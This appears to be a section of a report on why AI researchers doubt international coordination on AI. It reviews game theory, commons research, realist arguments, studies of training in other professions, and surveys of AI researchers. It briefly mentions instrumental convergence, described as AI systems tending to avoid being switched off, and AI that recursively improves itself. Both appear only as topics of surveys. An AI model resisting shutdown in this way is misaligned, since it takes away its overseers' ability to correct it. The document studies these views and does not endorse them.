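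Axelrod explains how cooperation can arise even in a real prisoner's dilemma if the players keep meeting. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play each other repeatedly. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. A second tournament drew many more entrants, all of whom knew the first result, and Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod also describes soldiers on the western front in 1915 who left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could easily have shelled theirs. The two sides had no common authority, and the soldiers were disobeying their own commanders.

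Repeated play supports cooperation only if players care enough about future rounds and don't know which round will be the last. If they know, they will defect in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Repeated play is therefore less reassuring to someone who thinks the first country with sufficiently advanced AI will never need to bargain again.

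The speed of detection matters too. Suppose a player in Axelrod's dollar game starts cheating in every round, and the other player retaliates on discovering it. The cheater gets $5 a round until then and $1 a round afterwards, while cooperating would have earned $3 a round. If the other player finds out after one round, cheating earns less on average than cooperating when the chance of each further round is above 50%. If discovery takes five rounds, that chance has to be above 87%. Axelrod concludes that arms control agreements can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they add up to a serious advantage.

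Jervis likewise thinks inspection can help when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, because it calms immediate fears and gives warning of trouble. Breaking a large bargain into small steps also helps, because neither side loses much if the other cheats at any one step. Technical people have a lot to contribute to inspection, which atomic scientists worked on from the 1940s. For AI, the key questions are how much computing power a forbidden project would need, how easily a company could hide it, and how long it would take to produce a dangerous lead. An alignment researcher who has good reason to think that such projects need little computing power, are easy to hide and could quickly produce a dangerous lead has a strong argument against an agreement, whether or not they have read about treaties.

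None of this makes an agreement permanent or certain. In an article on arms control, Jervis accepts that only a world government could eliminate the possibility of war, but less ambitious goals don't require one. He also doesn't think more trust is always better. In the 1930s, British leaders who had learned to worry about needless conflict treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances, with disastrous results.

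### What people manage without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying a similar assumption about shared resources. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource such as a pasture will ruin it, which became known as the tragedy of the commons. A fisherman who catches less gives up income, and if the neighbours don't do the same, the fish disappear anyway. Ostrom's *Reflections on the Commons* notes that scholars have often modelled this argument as a prisoner's dilemma and applied the idea to everything from urban crime to international cooperation.

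Ostrom (2000) sets out why theorists thought people couldn't escape coordination problems by making their own rules. Rules benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to create them, so a group that cannot agree to catch fewer fish should also fail to agree on rules about fishing. Enforcement has the same problem, because whoever punishes a rule-breaker bears the burden while everyone benefits. People who think an AI treaty would need a world government seem to reason the same way, that if states can't restrain themselves, they can't set up and pay for an inspectorate either.

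Yet people often do make and enforce such rules. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, describes experiments in which simply letting participants talk to each other reduced overharvesting and raised their joint earnings, although game theorists had predicted that talk would make no difference. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always protect resources better than their users do. Her book *Governing the Commons* criticises analysts who presume that every commons problem is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) argues that the tragedy of the commons depends on particular assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under and the resource itself.

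This is good evidence that cooperation doesn't always need a central authority, but it's much weaker evidence about rival governments. Farmers who share a canal can often see how much water their neighbours take, and they expect to live beside them for years. They also usually live under a state that can stop disputes from turning violent.

Ostrom and Axelrod also disagree about trust. Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014) quotes her as saying that without it, "people won't cooperate unless immediately facing a gun". Axelrod thinks players can cooperate without trust if they expect to keep dealing with each other. If Ostrom is right about states as well as villages, her research makes an agreement between the United States and China look less likely. If Axelrod is right, trust matters less than whether each country can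 quickly see what the other is doing.

### The realists' reply

Many international-relations scholars know all these arguments and still expect little from cooperation. They include realists, who think states compete for power because no higher authority can protect them. One prominent realist, John Mearsheimer, sets out the opposing argument at length in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) before rejecting it.

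The opponents whose argument is closest to Axelrod's are liberal institutionalists, such as Robert Keohane. They agree that states are selfish and have no ruler, but argue that agreed rules can change what a state finds worthwhile. Rules can make states deal with each other more often, so that a cheat has more to lose. They can also link separate issues, so that cheating on one may bring retaliation on another. Finally, they can require states to share information, which gives victims early warning, and make later agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. Mearsheimer agrees that such institutions are not a world government, because states must choose to obey the rules.

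His first objection is that cheating is far more dangerous in military matters than in trade. Tit for Tat requires a player to survive the other side's first defection, and a state that is cheated militarily may not survive. Institutionalists largely accept this. Charles Lipson, an institutionalist himself, wrote that the prospects for cooperation were "more impoverished" in security than in economics. The objection applies to AI if a secret project could produce a decisive advantage before anyone noticed, but it is much weaker if progress is gradual and visible.

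Mearsheimer also argues that states care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with their rivals, because a richer rival can build a stronger army. A bargain that benefits both sides may therefore fail if it benefits one side more. As evidence he cites a study of international communications in which states worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Another study found the same concern in American policy toward Japan, an ally, over fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Keohane later admitted that he had paid too little attention to relative gains.

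To apply this objection to Grace's model, suppose a state cares only about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. A lone builder expects to finish 19 − 20p ahead, where p is the risk of disaster, so building is always the better choice unless that risk is above 95%. For a state that cared only about its own payoff, the boundary was 45%. But a state that wanted to survive would not ignore its own destruction like this, and Mearsheimer assumes that survival is states' most basic goal. Realism is therefore a strong argument for expecting a race if leaders think the risk is small, but a weak one if they think building would probably kill them.

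Realists accept that rivals can reach agreements. Mearsheimer mentions the arms control deals between the United States and the Soviet Union, and says such deals are possible when they roughly match the balance of power and address worries about cheating. But he doubts that they do much to change how states behave. The great powers cooperated a lot in the forty years before 1914 and then went to war. A realist might expect two countries to reach an AI agreement while they are about level, and expect it to collapse when one pulls ahead.

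In a published reply to Mearsheimer, Ruggie points out that American policymakers after 1945 also pursued institutional aims, including the United Nations, NATO and a more united Europe, over realists' objections. This is evidence that governments don't always think as realists say they do, but it doesn't refute Mearsheimer's claims that the balance of power kept the peace in Europe and that NATO was mainly a tool of American power.

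The political scientist Robert Powell offers another response, that relative gains matter little when military technology means an aggressor would lose more than it gained. If he is right, part of the dispute between realists and institutionalists depends on Jervis's question about attack and defence, and for AI, technical researchers know more about that question than most political scientists do.

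A technical researcher who studied this literature would have good reason to stop saying that coordination requires a world government, since even Mearsheimer doesn't think so. Their estimate of the chance of an AI agreement might rise if they had never considered inspection or repeated play, or fall if they had never considered relative gains. If a briefing changed researchers' reasons but not their average estimate, ignorance of political science would be a poor explanation of their pessimism. Surveys that include policy specialists, such as the one the Council on Foreign Relations ran in 2026, are a less direct test of that explanation, because the specialists may differ from technical researchers in much more than what they have read.

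## What studies of other professions show about training and selection

Two professions can disagree about which of them does more good even if everyone in both reasons honestly. Suppose alignment and coordination are equally tractable, with a true tractability of 0 on some scale. Each newcomer to AI safety estimates both. The estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 unit of the truth. Each newcomer then joins whichever field looks more tractable.

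Because the variances of independent errors add, the difference between a newcomer's two estimates has a standard deviation of √2. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so a newcomer's two estimates are √2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π ≈ 1.13 apart on average. Everyone joins the field with the higher estimate, so members rate their own field an average of 1.13 above the other. The two estimates average 0, so members on average rate their own field 0.56 too high and the other field 0.56 too low. The calculation is the same for both fields, so policy researchers underrate alignment as much as alignment researchers underrate coordination.

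An outsider surveying the alignment researchers in this model would find the double standard that critics complain about, even though none of the researchers were biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A newcomer who knew this could put less trust in the highest estimate. How much less depends on how widely fields differ in tractability, and people in AI safety have little data on that.

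People also choose jobs for other reasons, such as aptitude and pay. If those reasons count for as much as the estimates do, the gap falls from 1.13 to 0.80. The fields may also differ in tractability. If one is more tractable by 1 unit and newcomers go only by their estimates, 76% of them join it and overestimate its advantage by 0.58 on average. The 24% who join the other field misjudge the difference by 1.83 on average. Errors are larger in the smaller field in this version of the model because people join it only if they misjudge the difference by more than 1 unit. Departures can widen the gap, since people who leave because they now think the work is too hard, as at least one safety researcher reportedly did, no longer count among the field's members.

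All this applies only where people choose a field because of what they think is feasible. That fairly describes someone deciding between alignment research and AI governance, but an 18-year-old choosing a computer science degree has probably never thought about AI treaties. Sorting could still separate computer scientists from political scientists, but only indirectly, for instance if people who dislike politics prefer computers.

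In this model the whole gap exists on the day members join, so new members' answers are the most useful data for distinguishing selection from training and motivated reasoning. The gap should then shrink as members learn more.

People who switch fields can help distinguish selection, motivated reasoning and training, because each predicts a different timing for changes in their views. If selection is responsible, they change their minds and then move. If motivated reasoning is responsible, they may move for an unrelated reason, such as a layoff, and change their minds afterwards. If training is responsible, they should keep much of their old outlook for years in the new job. Researchers have collected some of this evidence for lawyers, doctors, engineers and economists.

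### Habits of reasoning

The strongest evidence that a discipline changes how people think comes from *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett. They tested new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, then retested many of them two years later. On one question, students had to explain why baseball's leading batter averages about .450 two weeks into a season, when nobody has ever finished a season that high. (The early figure is probably luck.) Other questions required them to notice a missing comparison, or to work out which health forms an airport official must flip over to enforce a vaccination rule. The researchers used ordinary verbal questions as a control.

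Psychology and medical students became much better at the statistical questions, including those about everyday life, while law and chemistry students did not improve reliably. Law, medical and psychology students improved on the if-then problems, but chemistry students did not. Among the students who took the test twice, the four disciplines had not differed reliably on either kind of question when they arrived, so selection can't explain the differences two years later. Practice can't explain them either, since medical students who took the test twice within six weeks scored no higher the second time.

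Few students dropped out of the study, except in chemistry. The researchers retested 87 of 91 medical students, 77 of 88 law students and 24 of 25 psychology students, but only 18 of 31 chemistry students, because the rest had left the programme. Those who left had lower admission scores. If the researchers had compared first-year students with third-year students instead of retesting the same students, the departures would have made chemistry courses look slightly more effective than they were.

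A partial repeat at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year and third-year students. In the more social branches of psychology, first-year students scored 40.5% on the statistical questions and third-year students scored 64.2%. In chemistry, the scores were 29.0% and 33.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the branches of psychology closest to natural science, third-year students did slightly worse than first-year students, but these groups had only nine and eight members. Lehman and colleagues split psychology by branch after finding a smaller overall improvement than in Michigan, and they caution against relying on the split.

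The critics' argument depends on habits from a discipline carrying over into everyday judgments, and here they did. But the students gained whichever tools their discipline taught, and no discipline made its students reliably worse at anything. Machine learning involves a lot of statistics, so AI researchers should resemble the psychologists on these questions more than the chemists. The complaint about AI researchers is closer to what the authors write about chemists, who enjoy "the luxury of not being confronted with messy problems" and so don't learn some rules that matter in everyday life. If computer science is like this, it leaves people without some of the tools for thinking about politics, rather than teaching them that politics is hopeless. A course or a good briefing could supply those tools.

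### Engineers and public welfare

Engineering is closer to AI research than chemistry is, but the evidence there is less consistent. The sociologist Erin Cech, in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), followed 326 engineering students from their first year until 18 months after graduation. More than half attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the rest attended the University of Massachusetts, Olin College or Smith College. She asked how important it was to them personally to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help people in need. The average score fell by about 7% over four years, from 2.94 to 2.74. According to a university summary of the study, interest in public welfare did not recover among those who took engineering jobs.

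Cech's *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), an earlier version of the research, covers 245 of these students and shows larger declines. On a five-point scale of importance to a successful career, their rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 in the first year to 3.94 in the third. Their rating for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55.

Cech attributes the decline to a professional culture with three related beliefs: that social and political concerns have no place in "real" engineering, that technical skills deserve more respect than social ones, and that success comes from individual talent and effort. As evidence, she shows that students who thought their programme stressed ethics, policy and a broad education tended to lose less of their concern. The relationship is weak, though, and her statistical model in the 2010 paper explains less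 than 6% of the variation in how much students' social concern changed. Students rated both their own concern and their programme's emphasis, so those who already cared about ethics may have been quicker to notice it in their courses. She also had no comparison group from other subjects, and students might become less idealistic at that age whatever they study.

In a later study, *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) did not reproduce the decline. They asked 278 students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines four questions very similar to Cech's, in their first year and again in their last. The average score went from 2.971 to 2.952, a change that could easily be due to chance. The starting score was almost the same as in Cech's sample, so her students were not unusually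 idealistic when they arrived.

The two studies covered different universities, and Cech's students began in 2003, while the later group began in 2015 and was at university during the 2016 presidential election. Keeping up with politics became more important to the later group during their degree, and they increasingly rejected the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. But in every survey they ranked health and safety first and social considerations last among seven factors in engineering work. About 70% of the original respondents missed at least one of the three surveys, although their first answers were similar to those of the students who completed all three. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern*, planned to ask Cech's questions every year at five California State University campuses, starting in autumn 2025,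 so their first full four-year comparison is still some years away.

Concern for the public is also the wrong quality to measure in alignment researchers. Many of them chose the work because they fear for humanity, but a researcher can care a great deal about the public and still think politics is a waste of time. Howland and colleagues cite a more relevant finding from 1993, when the education researcher Alexander Astin reported that engineering graduates were more likely than other graduates to be pessimistic about their ability to change society. If that also holds for computer science, people may already have some of their pessimism about coordination when they enter AI safety. But an engineer who doubts their own power to change society may still think governments can change it.

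### Economics students and cooperation

Economists have debated for decades whether studying economics makes people less cooperative or whether less cooperative people choose to study it. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students at Cornell University play the prisoner's dilemma once with each of two partners, for real money. The students met and talked first, then chose in private. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Economics majors are more often male, and men defected more than women. When the researchers adjusted for sex, year of study and the rules about promises, the gap was about 17 percentage points among students who had treated both partners the same way.

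The gap in defection between economics majors and other students almost vanished when students could talk and promise to cooperate. Without promises, economics majors defected 71.8% of the time and other students 47.3%. With promises, the rates were 28.6% and 25.9%, even though nobody could enforce the promises or find out who had broken them.

To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared students in the first two years of college with those in the last two, in the games without promises. Defection among non-economists was 53.7% in the younger group and 40.2% in the older one. Among economics majors it was 73.7% and 70.0%. Frank and colleagues suggest that economics courses may have kept economics majors from becoming more cooperative with age the way other students did. But the gap was already 20 points in the younger group, about two-thirds of the roughly 30-point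 gap in the older one. Early economics courses could explain some of that initial gap. The younger and older students were different people, so students changing their major could explain some of the increase between the two groups.

The researchers also surveyed two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class at the start and end of one term. They asked whether a small-business owner would report a billing error in the owner's favour, whether a stranger would return a lost envelope with $100 in it, and what the students themselves would do. More students became cynical in the economics class whose teacher emphasised the prisoner's dilemma than in the other economics class, and the fewest did in astronomy. This is better evidence of the effect of training because it tracks change in the same students, and it includes what they expected of other people. But a term is short, and nobody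 checked whether the cynicism lasted. Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person* (2014), by the managing editor of the journal that published the study, describes research in which people who had just read a short piece of economics were less inclined to condemn greed. Some of the apparent effect of education may therefore reflect only what was on the students' minds that day.

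Frank and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that economists differ from others is much more compelling than their evidence that training contributes to the difference. The evidence of a difference is also mixed. In a postal survey of professors, seven of the 75 economists (9.3%) reported giving nothing to charity, compared with between 1.1% and 4.2% of professors in other groups of disciplines. But the economists reported about as much volunteering as the other professors.

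Other studies have attributed economics students' lower cooperation to selection rather than training, or have found no such deficit. John Carter and Michael Irons had students play a game in which one person proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Economics majors kept more for themselves, but Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made". Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) argued in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that researchers should watch what students do outside the laboratory. They left stamped, addressed envelopes containing cash in classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56% of them, and students in other classes returned 31%. Each group had only a few dozen envelopes, so the result does not prove that economics students are more honest, but it is hard to reconcile with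 the idea that their training makes them selfish.

In a larger test, Frey and Meier (2003) used donation records from the University of Zurich, where students choose each term whether to give to two funds for needy students. They found that studying economics did not make students give less over time, and attributed the difference in giving between economics students and others to selection. Because the records cover real decisions by thousands of students, I expect them to be a better guide than a single laboratory game.

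Economics is a useful comparison because its students learn the same model of cooperation that many people apply to AI races. A computer scientist who meets that model in a game theory course or a blog post might become more cynical about other players, as the Cornell students did in the class that emphasised it. But choosing how to play a one-off game for a few dollars is different from judging whether governments can keep an agreement. Another result from Frank and colleagues is more relevant to that judgment. Almost all of a smaller group of students, whether or not they studied economics, said they would defect if they were certain their partner would. People who expect others not to cooperate, whether because of a course or their temperament, can therefore help bring about the outcome they predict.

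### Confidence in and outside one's field

The charge of overreach is that success in a technical subject makes people too sure of themselves in other subjects. Psychologists have tested a related idea by asking people about things that don't exist. In one study in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) showed 100 people 15 personal finance terms, three of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim familiarity with the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were fake did not remove the pattern. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist.

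However, the effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology overclaimed in biology in particular. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, because a computer scientist who feels ignorant about treaties should not overclaim about them. The risk is greater for someone who has read enough about arms control to feel informed.

Real expertise has a different effect from feeling like an expert. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024) combined 17 studies by the same three psychologists and found that people who know more about a subject are less likely to claim knowledge of fake terms in it. The effect is modest, but largest among people who regard themselves as experts. Political scientists should therefore be somewhat better than amateurs at noticing gaps in their own knowledge of treaties, as should alignment researchers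 with neural networks.

A little teaching may lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with made-up finance terms than students in a comparison class. The same was true of a class on psychology and law, and the difference was still there two years later. Students choose their classes, so the researchers also ran experiments that assigned people at random to a short training on GPS or on something else. Those who learned about GPS overclaimed more about it. Random assignment rules out selection, which makes this some of the cleanest evidence of a training effect in this report. A short briefing on treaties, meant to correct AI researchers' pessimism, could likewise make them more confident without making them much more accurate.

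People can also overrate their understanding of subjects they once studied in depth. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, both before and after writing out full explanations. More educated people judged themselves fairly accurately on generally familiar topics but overrated their understanding of topics from their own college major. Fisher and Keil's explanation is that people don't realise how much detail they have forgotten. This applies most clearly to people who have moved away from their original subject, such as a computer science graduate who now works in AI policy and still feels technically up to date. Active researchers may forget less because they use their knowledge every day.

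None of these experiments asked anyone to judge whether a large project was feasible. That judgment is harder to check than whether a term is fake, because a researcher cannot look up whether a treaty is tractable. The experiments support a general warning about confidence, but they give no reason to think that overconfident people will be pessimistic about politics. An overconfident amateur could just as easily expect their own hastily designed treaty to work.

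### Scientists and economists on climate damage

The closest parallel comes from climate change, where economists and natural scientists estimated the same uncertain outcome. In William Nordhaus's 1994 survey, *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change*, 19 experts estimated how much warming would cost the world economy. For 3°C of warming by 2090, their estimates ranged from no loss to 21% of world output. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

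Sorting is unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap, which is about 1.4 powers of ten. In the selection model, two professions end up 1.13 standard deviations apart. To produce that gap, newcomers' guesses about climate damage would need a standard deviation of about 1.24 powers of ten, or a factor of 17. People would also have to choose their profession because of those guesses, and hardly anybody becomes an economist because they expect climate damage to be small.

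A more natural explanation is that the two professions know different things. Natural scientists know how ecosystems respond to rapid change, and economists know how farmers and firms adapt when prices move. The two groups were also partly counting different things, since experts who expected large losses tended to put more of them outside the market economy, such as the loss of species. People who argue about AI coordination can likewise misunderstand each other because they are counting different things.

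Training could also have contributed. Economists spend years studying how people adjust to scarcity, and may come to expect adjustment everywhere. Critics of AI safety similarly predict that people who study institutions will have more faith in them than engineers do. But Nordhaus's survey was small and included only a handful of natural scientists. He also surveyed each expert only once, so the results can't show whether the economists were already optimistic as students.

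No one could check the answers either, because the world had not warmed by 3°C. One respondent, a career atmospheric scientist, was amazed that economists would estimate economic loss from a single global temperature. An economist could have replied that atmospheric scientists know little about how economies adapt.

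## What technical researchers say about slowing and regulating AI

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that more than 60% of the roughly 125 alignment researchers who answered a 2024 survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Few thought the field was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrives, or that current research covered the plausible approaches well. The people in Grace's opening dialogue, by contrast, would rather design a perfect AI than ask anyone to stop building a dangerous one.

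The survey sampled only part of the field. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, posted its questionnaire on two online forums and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Alignment researchers were eligible only if they had current grant funding, which may have excluded many salaried company staff, though people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did take part. Most respondents were under 30, about nine in ten were men, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Readers of these forums had also had many chances to see arguments like Grace's.

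A researcher can want a pause while thinking it has almost no chance of happening, or oppose one while thinking governments could easily impose it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a conversation at the 2026 World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner said he would have liked AI progress to be naturally slower, but he opposed proposals for a pause because he thought they rested on baseless fears. On AE Studio's question, the two executives would count as supporters and Turner as an opponent, but their answers would not show what any of them thought governments could achieve.

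AE Studio also trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, to predict respondents' opinions from their personality and moral values. For the statement about a pause, the most useful predictor was how much a person valued liberty, which the questionnaire defined partly as resistance to excessive government control. The test included only personality and moral scores, so it can't show whether political values matter more than technical training or a person's employer. The ranking also doesn't show whether people who value liberty are more or less wary of a pause. If they are warier, as seems likely, they may object to government power without doubting that governments could impose a pause.

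AE Studio asked alignment researchers to predict their colleagues' answers as well as give their own, and they often misjudged each other. They wrongly expected most colleagues to think that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years, and they underestimated how hopeful colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before then. AE Studio did not ask them to predict colleagues' views on the feasibility of a treaty. Still, their errors on questions so central to their work are a reason to give somewhat less weight to both Grace's account of her community and the denials of it.

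### Doubts about red lines

Interviews give a better idea of why technical researchers doubt particular limits on AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. They discussed AI systems that do AI research and might therefore build better successors at an accelerating rate. Twenty of the 25 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their views on limits are more informative than those of researchers who see no danger and so have no reason to want a limit, feasible or not.

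The participants disagreed about red lines, and even supporters expected difficulties. Red lines are limits on AI capability or behaviour that, if crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

One difficulty in regulating AI is writing the rule. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger. For example, if a rule forbade any system that scores above 80% on a test of research skill, an inspector could check the score, but a developer could stop at 79% and still automate most of its research. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" would address the real worry, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. One participant pointed out that even a compiler, an ordinary program that translates code for a machine, includes a little intelligence and makes software run better.

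Participants also worried about verification and enforcement. A researcher at a leading company expected getting people to verify their compliance to be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

A former company researcher said that a red line drawn too early could hold back useful work, and one drawn too late would be useless. Another participant, at a leading company, thought that AI might soon automate some research without much consequence, which would make a threshold chosen today look silly in hindsight. This participant wanted rules that could change with the technology.

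The first objection draws on knowledge that technical researchers have and most diplomats lack. A scholar of arms control would partly agree with the second, since Axelrod and Jervis both argue that agreements depend on how quickly each side can detect cheating. But the step from inspection to authoritarian control resembles the belief that coordination needs a world government, a belief even realists reject. None of the objections that Field and colleagues report draws on the record of past treaties. This is what we would expect from the critics' argument from unfamiliarity, though it may also be because the interviewers asked mainly about AI rather than diplomacy.

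The questions may have encouraged objections as well. The interviewers asked whether measures to reduce the risks could do more harm than good. In an optional question, they described a treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, and asked whether this was good or bad and what could go wrong. Field and colleagues don't report a separate count of the answers about the treaty, so their results don't show whether people who doubted red lines in general also thought that countries could never agree on one.

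Many participants were more comfortable with transparency. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their own research, and giving outsiders more knowledge of the models that companies use internally. Ten of the 20 participants with a clear opinion expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. The paper's summary says that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but the detailed results show only five who clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. These statements could both be true, because a person can support both reporting rules and red lines. The smaller figure is safer to rely on, since the paper gives no count for the larger claim.

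Researchers can prefer transparency and still support coordination. If countries can keep an agreement only when they can see what the others are doing, compulsory reporting is a sensible place to start. It is also a much smaller demand than an international agreement, because a government can impose it on its own companies without a rival's consent.

In seven interviews, participants suggested that a government might step in to stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves. The participant who thought fixed thresholds would look silly also expected the FBI to raid a company that tried. More often, in 17 interviews, participants raised the fear that AI would develop faster than regulators and everyone else could adapt.

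### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues found a divide between company and university researchers over how AI would progress, but not over how to govern it. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical that progress would become explosive.

The paper reports that participants disagreed about red lines, but it does not report a split between company staff and academics. Everyone it quotes on the problems with red lines or the advantages of transparency was a current or former employee of a leading company, or worked for a nonprofit. That would fit a tendency for company researchers to resist limits on their employers, but a handful of quotations doesn't show how many participants held each view. Academics who doubt that progress will become explosive may also have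 had less to say about how to stop it.

The divide over progress still helps in judging the critics' theory, because people with broadly similar technical training disagree according to where they work, which their shared education cannot explain. Participants offered several explanations. Company researchers had watched models improve from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Academic culture rewards scepticism, and one participant said that raising such scenarios could get an academic "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another suggested that talking about them could cost a university group its funding. Strong believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, and companies have investors to impress. The interviews cannot separate the effects of knowledge, status, money and selection. They make it plausible that a researcher's employer affects their views on coordination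 more than their degree does, but nobody has tested this.

All these results come from a small, non-random sample. The researchers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts into positions for the charts.

### Unfamiliar arguments and low concern

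The critics' argument about unfamiliarity has a parallel in AI safety, a subject much closer to AI experts' own work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off.

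People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Of those who knew a good deal about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

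Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but the sample included AI safety researchers, who know AI safety terms and worry about the risks because of their jobs. They made up only about 9% of respondents, but their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. A gap that wide could produce much of the weak correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about the risks. The influence could also run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to learn the terms. Any finding that researchers who know little about treaties are pessimistic about them would have the same problem, because people who already think treaties are hopeless are unlikely to read about arms control.

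Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated nine statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, one might expect a good argument to shift opinions more. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with a history of arms control.

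### Machine-learning authors

The largest surveys cover people who publish at machine-learning conferences. Most of these researchers don't work on alignment, but their answers can help show whether technical education is associated with contempt for political institutions.

In 2019, AI researchers seemed to trust the United Nations to shape AI more than the American public did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Respondents rated how far they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The United Nations averaged 1.74, compared with 1.06 among the American public in a 2018 survey. The European Union averaged 1.98, and international scientific bodies averaged above 2. Respondents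 who did research in the United States gave its military 0.73, less than half the public's 1.56.

Nationality may explain part of that difference, because the authors came from many countries and the comparison group was American. People can also trust the United Nations to mean well without believing that it could get the United States and China to agree. But the result is evidence against a general disdain for international bodies among people with technical training.

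The researchers' answers on one issue look more like hopelessness. They rated how important it was over the next ten years for companies and governments to "carefully manage" each of 13 issues. Risks from competition between the United States and China came last, at 1.77 out of 3, while the public rated them 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought the risks were real but that careful management would not help. Respondents may equally have thought that the rivalry mattered less than biased courts or unsafe cars. Those who took their first degree in China rated the issue 2.26, compared with 1.59 for those who took it in Europe, so people with similar technical training differed considerably by region.

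Many of these researchers also accepted limits on their own profession. Fifty-nine per cent wanted research institutions to discuss possible harms before publishing work. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, though it's easier to say this in a survey than to do it. One precedent was a petition against a military AI project that about 3,000 Google employees signed in 2018, after which the company decided not to renew the contract. This is close to Grace's idea that stigma and professional norms can hold a technology back without a treaty.

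Grace herself leads the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. For Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 authors answered questions in October 2023. One asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
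| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which amounts to perfect coordination. About two-thirds preferred the current speed or faster. Most machine-learning authors in 2023 therefore didn't want a slowdown, whether or not they thought coordination was possible.

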